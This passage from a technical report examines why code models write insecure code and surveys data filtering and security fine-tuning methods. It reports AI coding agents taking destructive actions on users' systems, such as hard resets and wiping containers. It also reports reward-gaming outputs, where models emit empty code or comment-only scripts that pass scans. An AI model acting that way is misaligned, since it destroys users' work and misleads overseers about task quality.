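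The cause need not be the reward. OpenAI may have selected different public code for Sol or given some of it more weight. Sol's card describes the training data only as including public internet material, information from partners, and contributions from users, trainers and researchers. Sol may also do more in each turn. OpenAI's simulation started both models from the same point, but a more persistent model could run more commands before stopping, which would give it more chances to destroy something even if each command were no riskier.

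Prompts that urge persistence also increase severe actions, even when the model is unchanged. Models seem to do better with rules about when to ask first. When OpenAI gave models a policy on which actions need a user's confirmation while they operate a computer, Sol scored 0.93 on general confirmations, close to the 0.94 of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Sol can therefore still ask for confirmation. It may have more trouble when no rule applies and it has to decide for itself whether an action is acceptable.

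Ability also seems to matter. Luna scored 0.73 on avoiding overwrites, and Sol scored 0.83. Both belong to the same family and were presumably trained on much of the same public code, but a smaller model may be worse at tracking who changed what.

Public code can still supply commands such as `git reset --hard`, which a model must have seen before it can misuse them. Rewards in later training, along with instructions, can then make the agent more or less likely to use them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, which fits this view well, though better safeguards in training and changes to the data could both have contributed. Complaints have continued. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, GPT-6 Sol user lasertiger claims more than $10,000 in losses, but a single unverified report can't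 show whether the rate of destructive actions has changed.

Comparing different companies' models would help, because the companies can all draw on the same public code but train with different rewards. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, as thezvi complains. A common test would ideally also include Google's Gemini. OpenAI could learn more by saving copies of a model before, during and after reinforcement learning, putting each in a container with a home directory full of files the user needs, and giving them all the same clean-up tasks. If the earliest copy deleted the files as often as the last, the reward would be an unlikely cause.

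## Filtering and repairing the training data

If unsafe public code teaches models to write unsafe code, a model trained on a cleaner version of the same code should write safer code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, treats pretraining data as the root cause. Researchers can test that view directly by retraining a model on changed data.

### Ways to change a corpus

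In the invented example used earlier, 54.5 of every 100 snippets were unsafe: 54 from tutorials and 0.5 from production code. If a filter removes half of the unsafe tutorial snippets, 73 snippets remain and 27.5 of them are unsafe:

27.5 / 73 = 37.7%

Removing 27 snippets roughly halves the number of unsafe ones, but their share falls by only about a third because the total shrinks too. Replacing those 27 with safe versions instead would lower the share to 27.5%.

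| Operation | What it needs | What it can miss | Unsafe share in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove flagged code | A program that recognises flaws | Flaws it has no rule for | 37.7%, if it removes half of the unsafe tutorial snippets |
| Replace old files with later, fixed versions | The files' public history | Flaws nobody has fixed | 27.5%, if it repairs that half |
| Rewrite flawed code | A model that can repair it, and tests | Repairs that break the code | 27.5%, if it repairs that half |
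| Change the mix of sources | A way to tell sources apart | Flaws common to every source | 43.5%, if production code rises from 10% to 30% |
| Label code by quality or setting | Accurate labels, and the right label on later requests | Mislabelled code | 5%, if every label is right |

At temperature zero, the model always writes the more likely version, so partial filtering can appear to fix the problem completely. In this example, the safe version becomes more likely than the unsafe one once the filter has removed more than 9 of the 54 unsafe tutorial snippets.

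Labelling keeps all the code. The developer puts a tag such as "tutorial" or "production" at the start of each file, trains on the tagged files, and later adds the "production" tag to users' requests. But if one label in five is wrong, the snippets tagged as production consist of 8 real production snippets and 18 from tutorials, and 43% of them are unsafe. Because tutorial code is so much more common in this example, almost 10% of the snippets tagged as production would still be unsafe even if the labeller were right 99% of the time.

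Accurate labels are hard to get. *Is AI already learning from our old, poor-quality code?*, an opinion piece on the site of the database-tool company Redgate, points out that beginners' code, simplified teaching examples and demonstrations of what not to do can look much alike in training data. He et al. describe DataMan, a labelling project for general text, which paid $13,858 to have large models label 35,700 documents. A small scorer trained on those labels was about 80% accurate. At the same 39 cents a document, having large models label all 583 million file versions in The Stack v2 would cost about $226 million, though newer models may do it for less.

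### A trial with five prompts

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) tested the simplest operation, removal. They ran Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet. It flagged 6,965, about 6%, for faults such as weak hashing, hard-coded passwords and SQL queries built by joining strings. They had expected 10% to 15%. Some of the warnings were false alarms, but there were too many warnings to check by hand, so they removed every flagged function.

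Xia and Alalfi then fine-tuned two copies of CodeT5, a small pretrained code model, one on all the functions and the other on the 106,846 that passed. They gave each copy five short requests that invite a security mistake. They sent each request three times, but each copy repeated its answer exactly, probably because of a low temperature, so the experiment produced only ten different programs.

| Request | Trained on everything | Trained on filtered code |
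|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a string with a key | Repeated checks, no encryption | Repeated checks, no encryption |
| Check whether a user exists in an SQL database | Username joined into the query | Placeholders |
| Run a shell command | Repeated checks, no command | Repeated checks, no command |
| Evaluate an expression | Does not work | Does not work |
| Load data from a file | Safe format (JSON) | Safe format (JSON) |

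Only the SQL request produced a clear security difference, and neither model's program for it ran without corrections. The filtered model used placeholders but repeated the same condition many times. Its function was also written to return `True` whenever the query ran, even if it found no matching user.

The causal claim predicts this difference, but it is a single result from models that mostly could not do the tasks. At a low temperature, a small shift in probability can reverse an answer, and ordinary variation between two training runs might cause such a shift. Xia and Alalfi describe their evidence as weak. Limited computing power also led them to cut off long inputs at 1,024 characters and train for only five passes through the data. And because CodeT5 had already been trained on other code, the filter could not remove patterns it had learned earlier.

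### A larger trial with Semgrep

Improta, Tufano and colleagues ran a much bigger version of this experiment in *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025). They collected 4.4 million Python functions with descriptions from The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2, and scanned them with 686 Semgrep rules. Most of the rules concern security, but others cover maintainability and good practice. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions, and another 0.84% had syntax errors.

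The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model, one on all the data and the other on what remained after they removed the flagged and broken functions. Each copy then wrote 551,641 functions from descriptions kept out of the training data.

| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on everything | Fine-tuned on filtered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that Semgrep flagged | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
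| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

HumanEval has 164 short programming problems, so the last two scores differ by only one or two problems. Removing about 6% of the training functions cut flagged output by 63% with almost no loss of correctness. Because the two copies differed only in their fine-tuning data, this is much stronger evidence that the data affects flagged output than a resemblance between a corpus and a model's output.

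The headline figure mostly concerns problems other than security, however. The paper gives the total number of issues and each category's share, which together imply these approximate counts:

| Type of issue | Trained on everything | Trained on filtered code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Good practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | −45% |
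| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | −32% |

Even the security figure includes changes that may not matter. When the description asked for a hash of a vehicle's listing ID, the first model used MD5 and the second used SHA-256. Semgrep flags MD5 because it is unsafe for signatures, but a hash of a listing ID may have no security purpose.

Improta and colleagues used Semgrep both to choose which functions to remove and to score the results. The second model may therefore have learned to avoid the patterns Semgrep flags while still making mistakes it can't detect. The researchers checked 400 of the flagged issues by hand and confirmed almost 98%, but that check does not measure missed flaws. Attacking both models' programs, or at least scanning them with a different analyser, would give a fairer result.

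Copying from the fine-tuning data doesn't explain every fault. The model often left the parentheses off method calls and wrote `if` statements whose two branches did the same thing, although both faults were rare in the functions it trained on. The model trained on filtered data still made mistakes that Semgrep flags, even though the researchers had removed every flagged example. It may have learned them in pretraining, from 2 trillion tokens that the researchers could not filter, or made them without any example to follow.

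Another experiment added bad examples instead of filtering them out. According to Improta and colleagues, Cotroneo and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of fewer than 700 functions, with varying amounts of vulnerable code. The share of vulnerable output rose more than proportionally with the amount of vulnerable training code. The experiment simulated a deliberate attack, but in both it and the filtering trial, changing the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data changed their share in the output.

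### Replacing files with their fixed versions

Jahanshahi and Mockus propose using version histories to repair a corpus, which requires no analyser:

1. Compute each file's Git hash, an identifier derived from its exact contents.
2. Look up the hash in World of Code, which holds over 26 billion file versions, to find commits in any public project that changed that exact file.
3. Replace the file with the version that the commit produced.
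4. Repeat the process, because the new version may also have a later fix.

Projects often copy files from one another, so a fix for one project's copy can come from a different project. Judging by commit messages, replacing outdated copies with updated ones would bring bug fixes to some 17 million file versions in The Stack v2. Half of the commits that made the updates date from June 2020 or earlier, about four years before the dataset came out.

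This method can't repair a flaw that nobody has fixed. Akhoundali and colleagues warned projects about the file-server flaw, but most did not fix it, so their flawed copies would stay in the corpus unchanged. New versions can also introduce bugs, and a file from another project may have a different licence.

Commits that fix a flaw often change other things too. *Large Language Models for Code* (2023) describes inspecting such commits by hand to exclude reorganised code and new features. He and colleagues report that fine-tuning on pairs of flawed and fixed code selected this way produced more secure and more correct code than fine-tuning on an unselected set about 19 times as large. Replacing millions of files automatically would include many of those unrelated changes. Jahanshahi and Mockus did not train a model to test whether such replacement helps.

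Deduplication can undo the repair, because training pipelines commonly group near-identical files and keep only one from each group, which may be an outdated version. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, ran a widely used deduplication script on every version of every file in a repository. The script keeps whichever version it reads first, regardless of date. In a random sample of 306 repositories, it typically kept the current version of only 52% of files, and in ten mature repositories only 40%. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest raised both figures to 94% and added little to the size of the corpus. Chopra did not train a model either, but the change takes so little work that even a small benefit would justify it.

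Newer files can also contain the answers to benchmark tasks. Chopra examined SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real bug reports, and found that a typical fix was still present in 18 later versions of the files it had changed. SusVibes also takes its tasks from public fixes, in this case for security flaws, so a model trained on repaired files could do better on it because it has already seen the secure code. BaxBench tasks start from an empty project, so they would be a fairer test of whether the repair changed the model's defaults.

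### Rewriting code and changing the mix

When flawed code has no fixed version, a model can rewrite it. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026) used GPT-4o to repair 26,579 PowerShell scripts in which a static analyser had found security issues. The analyser could confirm that the warnings were gone, but not that the scripts still worked. In a small check on scripts that had no warnings, 49 of 50 still worked after GPT-4o processed them. GPT-4o had replaced the contents of the other script with a comment stating that the script remained unchanged. An empty script passes a security scan, so a developer who judges rewrites only by their warnings could add code that does nothing to the training data.

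The rewriting model can also add unsafe defaults. Models hard-coded client secrets more often than Stack Overflow answers did, so a rewrite could repair an SQL query but add a hard-coded secret to the same file.

The main rewriting trials that He and colleagues describe measured whether code works, not whether it is safe. In one, SwallowCode, researchers filtered Python code with a syntax check and a style checker, then had a model rewrite it. Further pretraining on 50 billion tokens of this code improved scores on HumanEval-type tests more than the same training on code that a model had only scored for quality. Rewriting used 22% more computation than scoring. Automatic renaming lowered scores on MBPP, another set of short problems, by about 10 points, presumably because the tests call functions by name. *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators* also found that more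 readable training code improved results, but another project, DataRecipe, found no significant overall gain.

Changing the mix of sources has similarly uneven effects. In one trial in the review, removing long files helped a model with short problems when computing power was limited, but made it worse at modelling long files. The benefit on short problems disappeared with more training. The benefit of a security filter on a small, briefly trained model might also fade with more training.

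Developers of larger models filter their data, but the published accounts that He and colleagues reviewed rarely show what each filter achieved. The pipeline for The Stack v2 removes duplicates, malware and personal information, but its developers did not measure how each step affected the resulting models. The reports on earlier Qwen models and Code Llama also describe complete pipelines but don't include tests of every choice of data mixture. The result from a model with 1.3 billion parameters may or may not hold for a current one.

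Buyers of datasets sold as clean should ask for the same evidence, because "no known vulnerabilities" may mean only that one scanner reported none. A seller can test the benefit of cleaning by comparing models trained on the data with and without it.

### How much an analyser can remove

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, measured how many flaws two common analysers miss. Reviewers checked each of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o for one particular weakness and found it in 39% of them. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs, and 67% of its warnings were correct. Semgrep caught 54%, but only 52% of its warnings were correct. These figures imply that CodeQL also flagged about 11% of the safe programs and Semgrep about 32%.

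If the analysers made errors at the same rates in the invented corpus, filtering would have these results:

| Filter | Snippets removed, out of 100 | Unsafe share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54.5% |
| CodeQL | 23 | 47% |
| Semgrep | 44 | 45% |

Filtering with Semgrep would discard almost half of the corpus to lower the unsafe share by about ten percentage points. A real corpus should lose much less, since Semgrep flagged only 5% of the functions in the trial by Improta and colleagues. Far more of Semgrep's warnings were correct in that trial, perhaps because it mostly checked for issues of style and maintainability, while Firouzi and Ghafari used tasks prone to serious weaknesses and checked whether the weakness was present.

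A trained model may be a better filter than a static analyser. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* reports that a fine-tuned judge with 0.6 billion parameters was much better than static analysers at spotting insecure code, including on 142 human-labelled samples. A model that small might need little enough compute to run on a large corpus.

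A filter can examine only the text it receives. Morkonda and colleagues note that attackers can hide malicious code in docstrings, the descriptions inside functions, which scanners may skip. Other hazards depend on information outside the file. A filter that examines one function can't tell whether another file contains the database's access rules, or whether the `init-db` command will run on an empty database or one that already holds data.

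### Learning from flawed code and from changes

Removing flawed code might make a model worse at reviewing code. *Optimizing Code Embeddings and ML Classifiers for Python Source Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes how programs that detect vulnerabilities often learn from both the flawed and the fixed version of a file. A language model that had never seen a query vulnerable to injection might fail to recognise one. Neither filtering trial tested this. Researchers could do so by running Improta and colleagues' two models through Sun and colleagues' test, which asked agents to find flaws in code they had written. If filtering lowered the score, developers could label flawed code instead of removing it, or keep the articles that explain it.

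Clean code also doesn't teach a model how to change a live system. The safe way to rename a database column from `name` to `full_name` is to ship one release that writes to both columns, then a later release that writes only to `full_name`. Keeping only the newest version of each file is the best way to retain fixes, but it would discard the intermediate version that made the change safe.

Chopra recommends treating collections of edits differently, because the model should learn from their intermediate versions. One such collection, CommitPack, contains the file before and after each of 57.7 million commits. One training example could show the program starting to write to both columns, and another could show it stopping. But separate pairs don't show that the commits belong to one procedure. They also leave out the waiting, checking and backups between releases, which a model would have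 to learn about from deployment records or written procedures.

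## Fine-tuning models to write secure code

Cleaning a pretraining corpus helps only developers about to train a new model. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and may need fewer than a thousand examples. Researchers have reported large security gains from several fine-tuning methods, but many of those gains shrink or disappear when someone also tests whether the safer code works.

### Training on fixes

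SVEN, from 2023, learns from 803 pairs of programs in Python, C and C++. Both programs in a pair do the same job, but one has a flaw that the other fixes. SVEN learns a prefix, a short sequence of numbers that goes before the request and steers the model towards secure code. The model's weights stay the same.

The two programs in a pair are often nearly identical. In the library endpoint, for example, the fix changes only the query:

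```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM books WHERE title = '" + title + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM books WHERE title = ?", (title,))
```

Ordinary fine-tuning on the safe version would penalise wrong predictions anywhere in the program, including the import lines that both versions share. Suppose the program has 60 tokens and the fix changed 6 of them. If the average penalty is 0.3 for a shared token and 2 for a changed one, the shared tokens contribute 16.2 of the total of 28.2. More than half of the penalty then has nothing to do with security. SVEN's security loss counts only the changed tokens:

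L = −Σₜ mₜ ln p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

Here mₜ is 1 for a token that differs between the two versions and 0 for a token they share. A separate term keeps the predictions for shared tokens close to the original model's, to protect the model's ability to write working code.

SafeCoder, from 2024, changes the model itself. It trains the model on 465 security examples covering 23 types of weakness, mixed with general programming requests to preserve its other skills. Training pushes the model towards the safe version of the code with a loss like the one above, and away from the flawed version with a penalty of −ln(1 − p) on each changed token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The penalty is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 and about 0.1 when p is 0.1.

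An experiment by Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, shows why the focus on changed tokens matters. They fine-tuned six small models on the secure halves of SVEN's pairs, and separately on the vulnerable halves, then compared how the weights moved. With ordinary fine-tuning, 86% to 96% of the weights moved in the same direction both times, so the models had mostly learned what the two halves have in common. With a loss focused on the changed tokens, only 13% to 52% did. Part of that drop occurs because the focused loss also trains each version of a model to reject the code the other version is trained to write.

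Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, reran SVEN and SafeCoder on the tests from their original papers. CodeQL found no weakness in 93.7% of the programs from CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN's secure prefix, and in 89% of those from SafeCoder's version of CodeLlama-7B. The prefix lowered CodeGen's score on HumanEval from 14.0% to 11.7%. But HumanEval uses different tasks from the security test, so these scores don't show whether the secure programs worked.

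Fine-tuning also reduces warnings in larger models. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* compared fine-tuning with three kinds of prompt on five models, including GPT-5, in ten risky scenarios. Fine-tuning left about 80% fewer weaknesses on average than the best prompting method. Some of the fixes introduced new weaknesses, often in code the model had added to check input. This study also relied on CodeQL, which doesn't test whether a program works correctly.

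### Training on preferences

ProSec, another method from 2024, uses synthetic pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, built around listed types of weakness. It trains the model to prefer the fixed answer, using direct preference optimisation. For a secure answer s and a vulnerable answer v to the same request, the loss is

L = −ln σ(β [ln(p(s) / p₀(s)) − ln(p(v) / p₀(v))])

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability before training started, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The bracket measures how much more the secure answer has gained than the vulnerable one. The constant β sets how much each unit of that gain affects the loss.

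The model from the start of this report favours the joined string by 9 to 1. Before training, the two probabilities equal their starting values, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the two answers equally likely, the odds shift by a factor of 9 and the bracket becomes ln 9. With β set to 0.5, σ then gives 0.75, and the loss falls to 0.29.

| | Placeholder | Joined string | Anything else | Loss |
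|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.69 |
| The model learns the safe query | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.29 |
| The model abandons both queries | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.29 |

The last row shows that training can lower this loss by making both answers less likely, because the loss depends only on how their probabilities have changed relative to each other. The model may then write something else most of the time, and that code may not work.

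*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found losses of this general kind when it re-tested ProSec's version of CodeLlama-7B on CyberSecEval, a benchmark that uses rules to detect insecure code. The share of safe answers rose from 64% to 77%, but the average score for doing what the request asked, as judged by a language model, fell from 36% to 14%. The researchers did not trace the cause, so the mechanism in the table is only one possible explanation.

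The focused loss that Wang, Das and colleagues used is also a preference loss. It compares the two answers only at the tokens where they differ and adds a small penalty for predicting the shared tokens badly, which should help prevent training from making both answers less likely.

### Rewards from a learned detector

Preference training uses pairs of answers that someone prepared in advance, whereas reinforcement learning needs something to score the model's own answers. Static analysers are slow, miss many flaws and often need code that compiles. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a model to do the scoring, in a method called SecCoderX:

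1. A large model reads real vulnerable code, imagines projects in which it might occur and writes requests likely to produce the same weakness. This gave 24,000 requests, covering 24 types of weakness in five languages.
2. A detector with 8 billion parameters learns to judge whether an answer contains the weakness that its request invites.
3. The coding model answers the requests, and the detector's verdicts feed into its reward.

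A reward for security alone would favour an empty program, which contains no flaws. Kadam's review describes a model that learned to write empty code or nothing but comments when its reward measured only quality. SecCoderX discourages this by comparing each answer with the one the model gave before training. For an answer in the right format, the reward is

R = 1 + S + L + S × L × (1 + A)

S is 2 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the answer's line count is between 30% below and 50% above the original's, −0.5 if the answer is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. A measures how similar the two programs' structures are, from 0 to 1.

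| Answer | S | L | A | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original answer, with its flaw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A slightly longer, fixed version | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| An empty program | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |

No step runs the code to check whether it works. The reward instead uses resemblance to the original answer as a proxy for correctness, so if the original didn't work, it favours a secure program with much the same faults. On four collections of labelled code, the detector caught 81% of the vulnerable samples on average, and only 59% of its warnings were correct.

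The researchers applied the method to CodeLlama-7B and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Their main measure resembles the secure-and-working rate but gives partial credit to safe programs that pass only some functional tests. The average score over two benchmarks rose from 20.0% to 21.9% for CodeLlama, from 28.4% to 31.9% for the smaller Qwen model and from 32.5% to 35.8% for the larger one. The paper's headline gain of about 10% is relative to these low starting scores. Functionality on the same tasks changed by −1.4 to +2.4 points.

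### Rewards for single tokens

A model trained with one score per program gets little information about which parts were good or bad. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher model to mark the tokens that implement a protection, such as a length check. Each marked token gets a fixed bonus. If the teacher also finds a weakness, the method divides a penalty evenly among all the tokens in the program.

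Suppose a 200-token program has one proper length check and one unrelated flaw. An invented penalty of 4, spread evenly over the program, gives each token −0.02. An invented bonus of 0.1 for each token in the length check raises those tokens to +0.08. Training can then reinforce the check while discouraging the rest of the program, whereas the penalty alone would discourage the check too.

SRCode uses 2,500 tasks built from real vulnerabilities of 14 types. The model first learns to find and repair flaws through ordinary fine-tuning, then to write secure code through reinforcement learning. The main test was CWEval, which runs short programs to check whether they work and are secure.

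| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CWEval tasks in C and C++ | Secure-and-working rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then token rewards | 38.5% |

The rate for Python also rose, from 45.0% to 54.2%. The score on one general programming benchmark rose from 65.9% to 69.5%, and the score on another stayed at 64.8%. The rate rose less for other models, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen improved by only 1.9 points in C and C++.

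CWEval has only 119 tasks across all its languages. When Kadam used it to compare techniques, the 95% margins of error were about 5 to 9 points, and they would be wider for C and C++ alone. The 9.6-point gain from SRCode may therefore be partly due to chance. The SecCoderX models' scores on CWEval changed by −0.9 to +3.9 points, which is within those margins.

### Reasoning about security without a reminder

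*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler et al., 2026) addresses unsafe defaults most directly, because it trains a model to consider security without being asked. In one example, QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, wrote a function that generates a welcome message for a web page. It inserted the user's name without escaping it, which allows cross-site scripting. When told to write secure code, it only removed the spaces around the name. After training, it identified the risk unprompted and escaped the name.

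The training data consists of 1,327 ordinary Python tasks in which a flaw was possible. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, followed detailed instructions for each one to list the likely weaknesses, draft the code and revise it against the list. The researchers then removed the instructions and trained QwQ on each task followed by R1's reasoning and code. The whole process cost less than $100.

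On CWEval, the share of QwQ's solutions that were both secure and working rose from 48.2% to 62.2%, a gain larger than Kadam's margins. The average gain across the four models tested was 9.3 points. Changes in scores on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, ranged from a 6.8% drop to a 2% rise, so some models lost a little general ability.

The gain was much smaller on BaxBench. These models rarely produced a working back end, so the researchers first trained them on 6,776 tasks in BaxBench's format. SecPI then raised the share of QwQ's programs that were both secure and working from about 18% to 22%. On average across the models, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 23 points, but the share of all programs that were both secure and working rose by only 2.3 points. Most programs still didn't work, and some of the extra security may have come with a loss of function.

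Prompting alone provided much of the benefit on CWEval. Given the same detailed instructions, the original QwQ produced secure, working code at a rate only 1.5 points below the trained model's. SecPI mostly makes the model behave by default as it would with a good prompt, which is useful because ordinary requests don't include that prompt.

Training on R1's answers was less effective when R1's instructions had named the weakness. The researchers explain that R1 then treated the weakness as a requirement and did not search for it, so QwQ never learned to search. A further experiment suggested that training on injection flaws helps with memory flaws and vice versa, but the labels in its results table appear to be swapped, so the size of the effect is unclear.

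### Adding and subtracting weights

The method that Wang, Das and colleagues propose, SecVecCoder, uses the two fine-tuned copies from their experiment on changed tokens. They subtract the original model's weights from those of the secure copy to get one set of changes, τₛ, and do the same with the vulnerable copy to get another, τᵥ. The final model is

W = W₀ + τₛ − 1.5 τᵥ

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and secure training raises it to 1.10 while vulnerable training lowers it to 0.94. The final value is 1.00 + 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.06 = 1.19, which is further from the vulnerable copy than secure training alone would reach. If both kinds of training had raised the weight to 1.10, the final value would be 1.00 + 0.10 − 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. The formula amplifies changes that distinguish secure training from vulnerable training and roughly cancels changes that both produce.

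The test had 17 tasks, such as returning an image from a folder or saving a visitor's message in a database. Unit tests checked whether the code worked, and CodeQL checked whether it was secure. Across the six models, which had 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, the share of code that was both secure and working rose by 2.1 to 36.0 points. Correctness changed by between −3.6 and +16.0 points.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained the most, rising from 60.0% to 96.0%, but only about 20 of those 36 points came from safer code. The rest came from more of the programs working, which suggests that training also taught the model how to handle this kind of task. The researchers chose the factor of 1.5 because it produced the best average on the same 17 tasks, which gives their method an advantage in the comparison with the others they tested. On 12 more tasks, which involved types of weakness absent from the training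 pairs, the gains ranged from 2.0 to 39.1 points.

### Rival papers' re-tests

Papers that introduce a new method usually retest older ones, and their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B conflict. The last column uses the measure that gives partial credit.

| Secure-and-working rate | Wang, Das and colleagues, CodeQL and unit tests | Quan and colleagues, CWEval in C and C++ | Wu and colleagues, average of two benchmarks |
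|---|---|---|---|
| No security training | 60.0% | 28.9% | 32.5% |
| SVEN | 64.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| SafeCoder | 75.3% | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| ProSec | Not tested | Not tested | 20.5% |

SafeCoder raised the rate by 15 points in one paper and lowered it by 10 and 12 points in the others, probably in part because the tests differ. The first paper uses CodeQL to check for one expected weakness in tasks that resemble SVEN's training examples, whereas CWEval runs attacks against the program.

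SafeCoder's effect on general ability may matter more. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, it raised CodeLlama's score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, from 26% to 35% but lowered the larger Qwen model's from 80% to 62%. SafeCoder's training includes general programming examples, which may have been better than CodeLlama's original training data but worse than Qwen's. If so, a security method needs new general examples for each generation of models. All three papers promote competing methods, so none is a neutral source.

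Tessa and colleagues evaluated three existing methods, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, on Python tasks with tests for both functionality and security. PromSec rewrites prompts instead of training a model.

| Share of all attempts | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL found no weakness | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Passed the tests for function and security | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Code did not work | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
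| No code at all | 20.6% | 26.6% | 0% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives about 11, 21.6 and 7, which matches the paper's headline claim that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. The comparison is harsh because CodeQL isn't meant to check whether code works. The paper also reports that 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs did not work, but in its results those figures are shares of all attempts.

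In one example of how the gap arises, CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated a PromSec program secure, even though it crashed immediately when it tried to read a web request as a dictionary.

This test did not include the original models, so the study doesn't show that the methods made them worse. SVEN's models are old and solve at most 17% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, so they might have failed most of these tasks anyway. The exact rates are also uncertain. A stricter count in the same paper, which requires every analyser and test to agree, gives higher rates than the tests alone, which should be impossible.

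The trained behaviour was also sensitive to wording. In the original CodeQL tests, rewriting comments as a student's informal questions lowered SVEN's security rate by about 9 points and SafeCoder's by about 3. With the same rewording, only 1.3% of SafeCoder's attempts passed the joint test, and more than half produced no code.

### Kadam's comparison with best-of-n

A team that wants safer code could also skip fine-tuning, sample several answers from the model and keep the best. This method, called best-of-n, is the baseline in Kadam's controlled comparison. Kadam discards answers that fail the public tests, then picks the remaining answer with the fewest analyser warnings.

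In the first experiment, Kadam fine-tuned two Gemma 4 models in three ways, rewarding or selecting code that passed its tests and raised few warnings. These were generic versions of each kind of training, not SafeCoder or the other published methods. Each fine-tuned model also drew four answers and kept the best, so any difference from ordinary best-of-four comes from the training. These are the results for the 31-billion-parameter model:

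| | Programs with a security warning | Secure and working, CWEval | Secure and working, BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 44.8% | 49.5% | 33.0% |
| Original model, best of four | 35.6% | 55.4% | 40.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32.1% | 53.7% | 36.7% |
| Preference training | 28.5% | 54.8% | 39.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 56.2% | 38.2% |
| 95% margin, compared with best of four | ±2.9 | ±7.4 | ±3.8 |

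All three kinds of training reduced the analysers' warnings by more than the margin. But none changed either secure-and-working rate by more than the margin, and the same was true of the other Gemma model.

The second experiment compared 66 published techniques on the same 31-billion-parameter model. The techniques target security, readability or speed. They include prompts, review by other models, and ten training methods, such as SafeCoder. Kadam reran the training methods on Gemma, using the original data where it was available. Of the 52 techniques whose published results could be checked, 48 came within 5% of those results.

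Of 66 techniques, each judged on its main target, only CodeChain, which aims to improve readability, beat best-of-n by more than the 95% margin. Another 22 did worse by more than the margin, and 43 were within it. Chance alone would produce about two such wins in 66 comparisons. Of the 29 security techniques, 23 produced code with fewer warnings from CyberSecEval's detector than best-of-n did, but only 6 had a higher rate of secure, working code on CWEval, and none by more than the margin.

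This result is only limited evidence against fine-tuning, because best-of-n averaged about four model calls per task, while nearly all the trained models used one. Seven of the ten training methods improved on a single answer from the original model on every measure of their target. Three did so against best-of-two, and none did so against the four-call version. These counts do not account for the margins, but they suggest that training can improve a model's first answer. Best-of-n leaves the model's default unchanged and filters its answers, which requires extra model calls for every request.

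The comparison also covers only one mid-sized model and mostly single functions. Its typical margin of error on CWEval was about 6 points, so it could easily miss a real gain of 2 or 3. A gain of 14 points, like the one reported for SecPI on QwQ, should have been visible.

### Agents in existing repositories

SRCode, SecPI and SecVecCoder all raise the share of code that is both secure and working, according to their own papers, and SecCoderX's paper reports a gain on a version of that measure that gives partial credit. The evidence is strongest for SecPI, because its gain on CWEval exceeds the likely margin of error and it also improved results on complete back ends. SafeCoder's gain depends on which test is used, and ProSec's gain disappeared when the code also had to work.

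None of these papers tests whether a trained model writes safer code as an agent in an existing repository. Kadam ran the fine-tuned Gemma models as agents on DeepSWE, but measured only whether their code worked. The 31-billion-parameter model completed 15.5% of tasks before training and about 14% afterwards, a difference within the margin of error. Models this weak finish too little repository work to show much about how secure their code is.

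Fine-tuning a model to write safer single functions might not make its code safer in real projects, because the agent may still copy nearby unsafe code, as the agents that Sun and colleagues tested did. Many flaws in real projects also depend on other files, which the short training examples don't include. A method that did work in these projects would have plenty of room to help, since even the strongest current models often write insecure code there.

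These methods, like cleaner training data, teach a model what code to write but not how to change a live system. OpenAI's training against destructive actions addresses that problem more directly.
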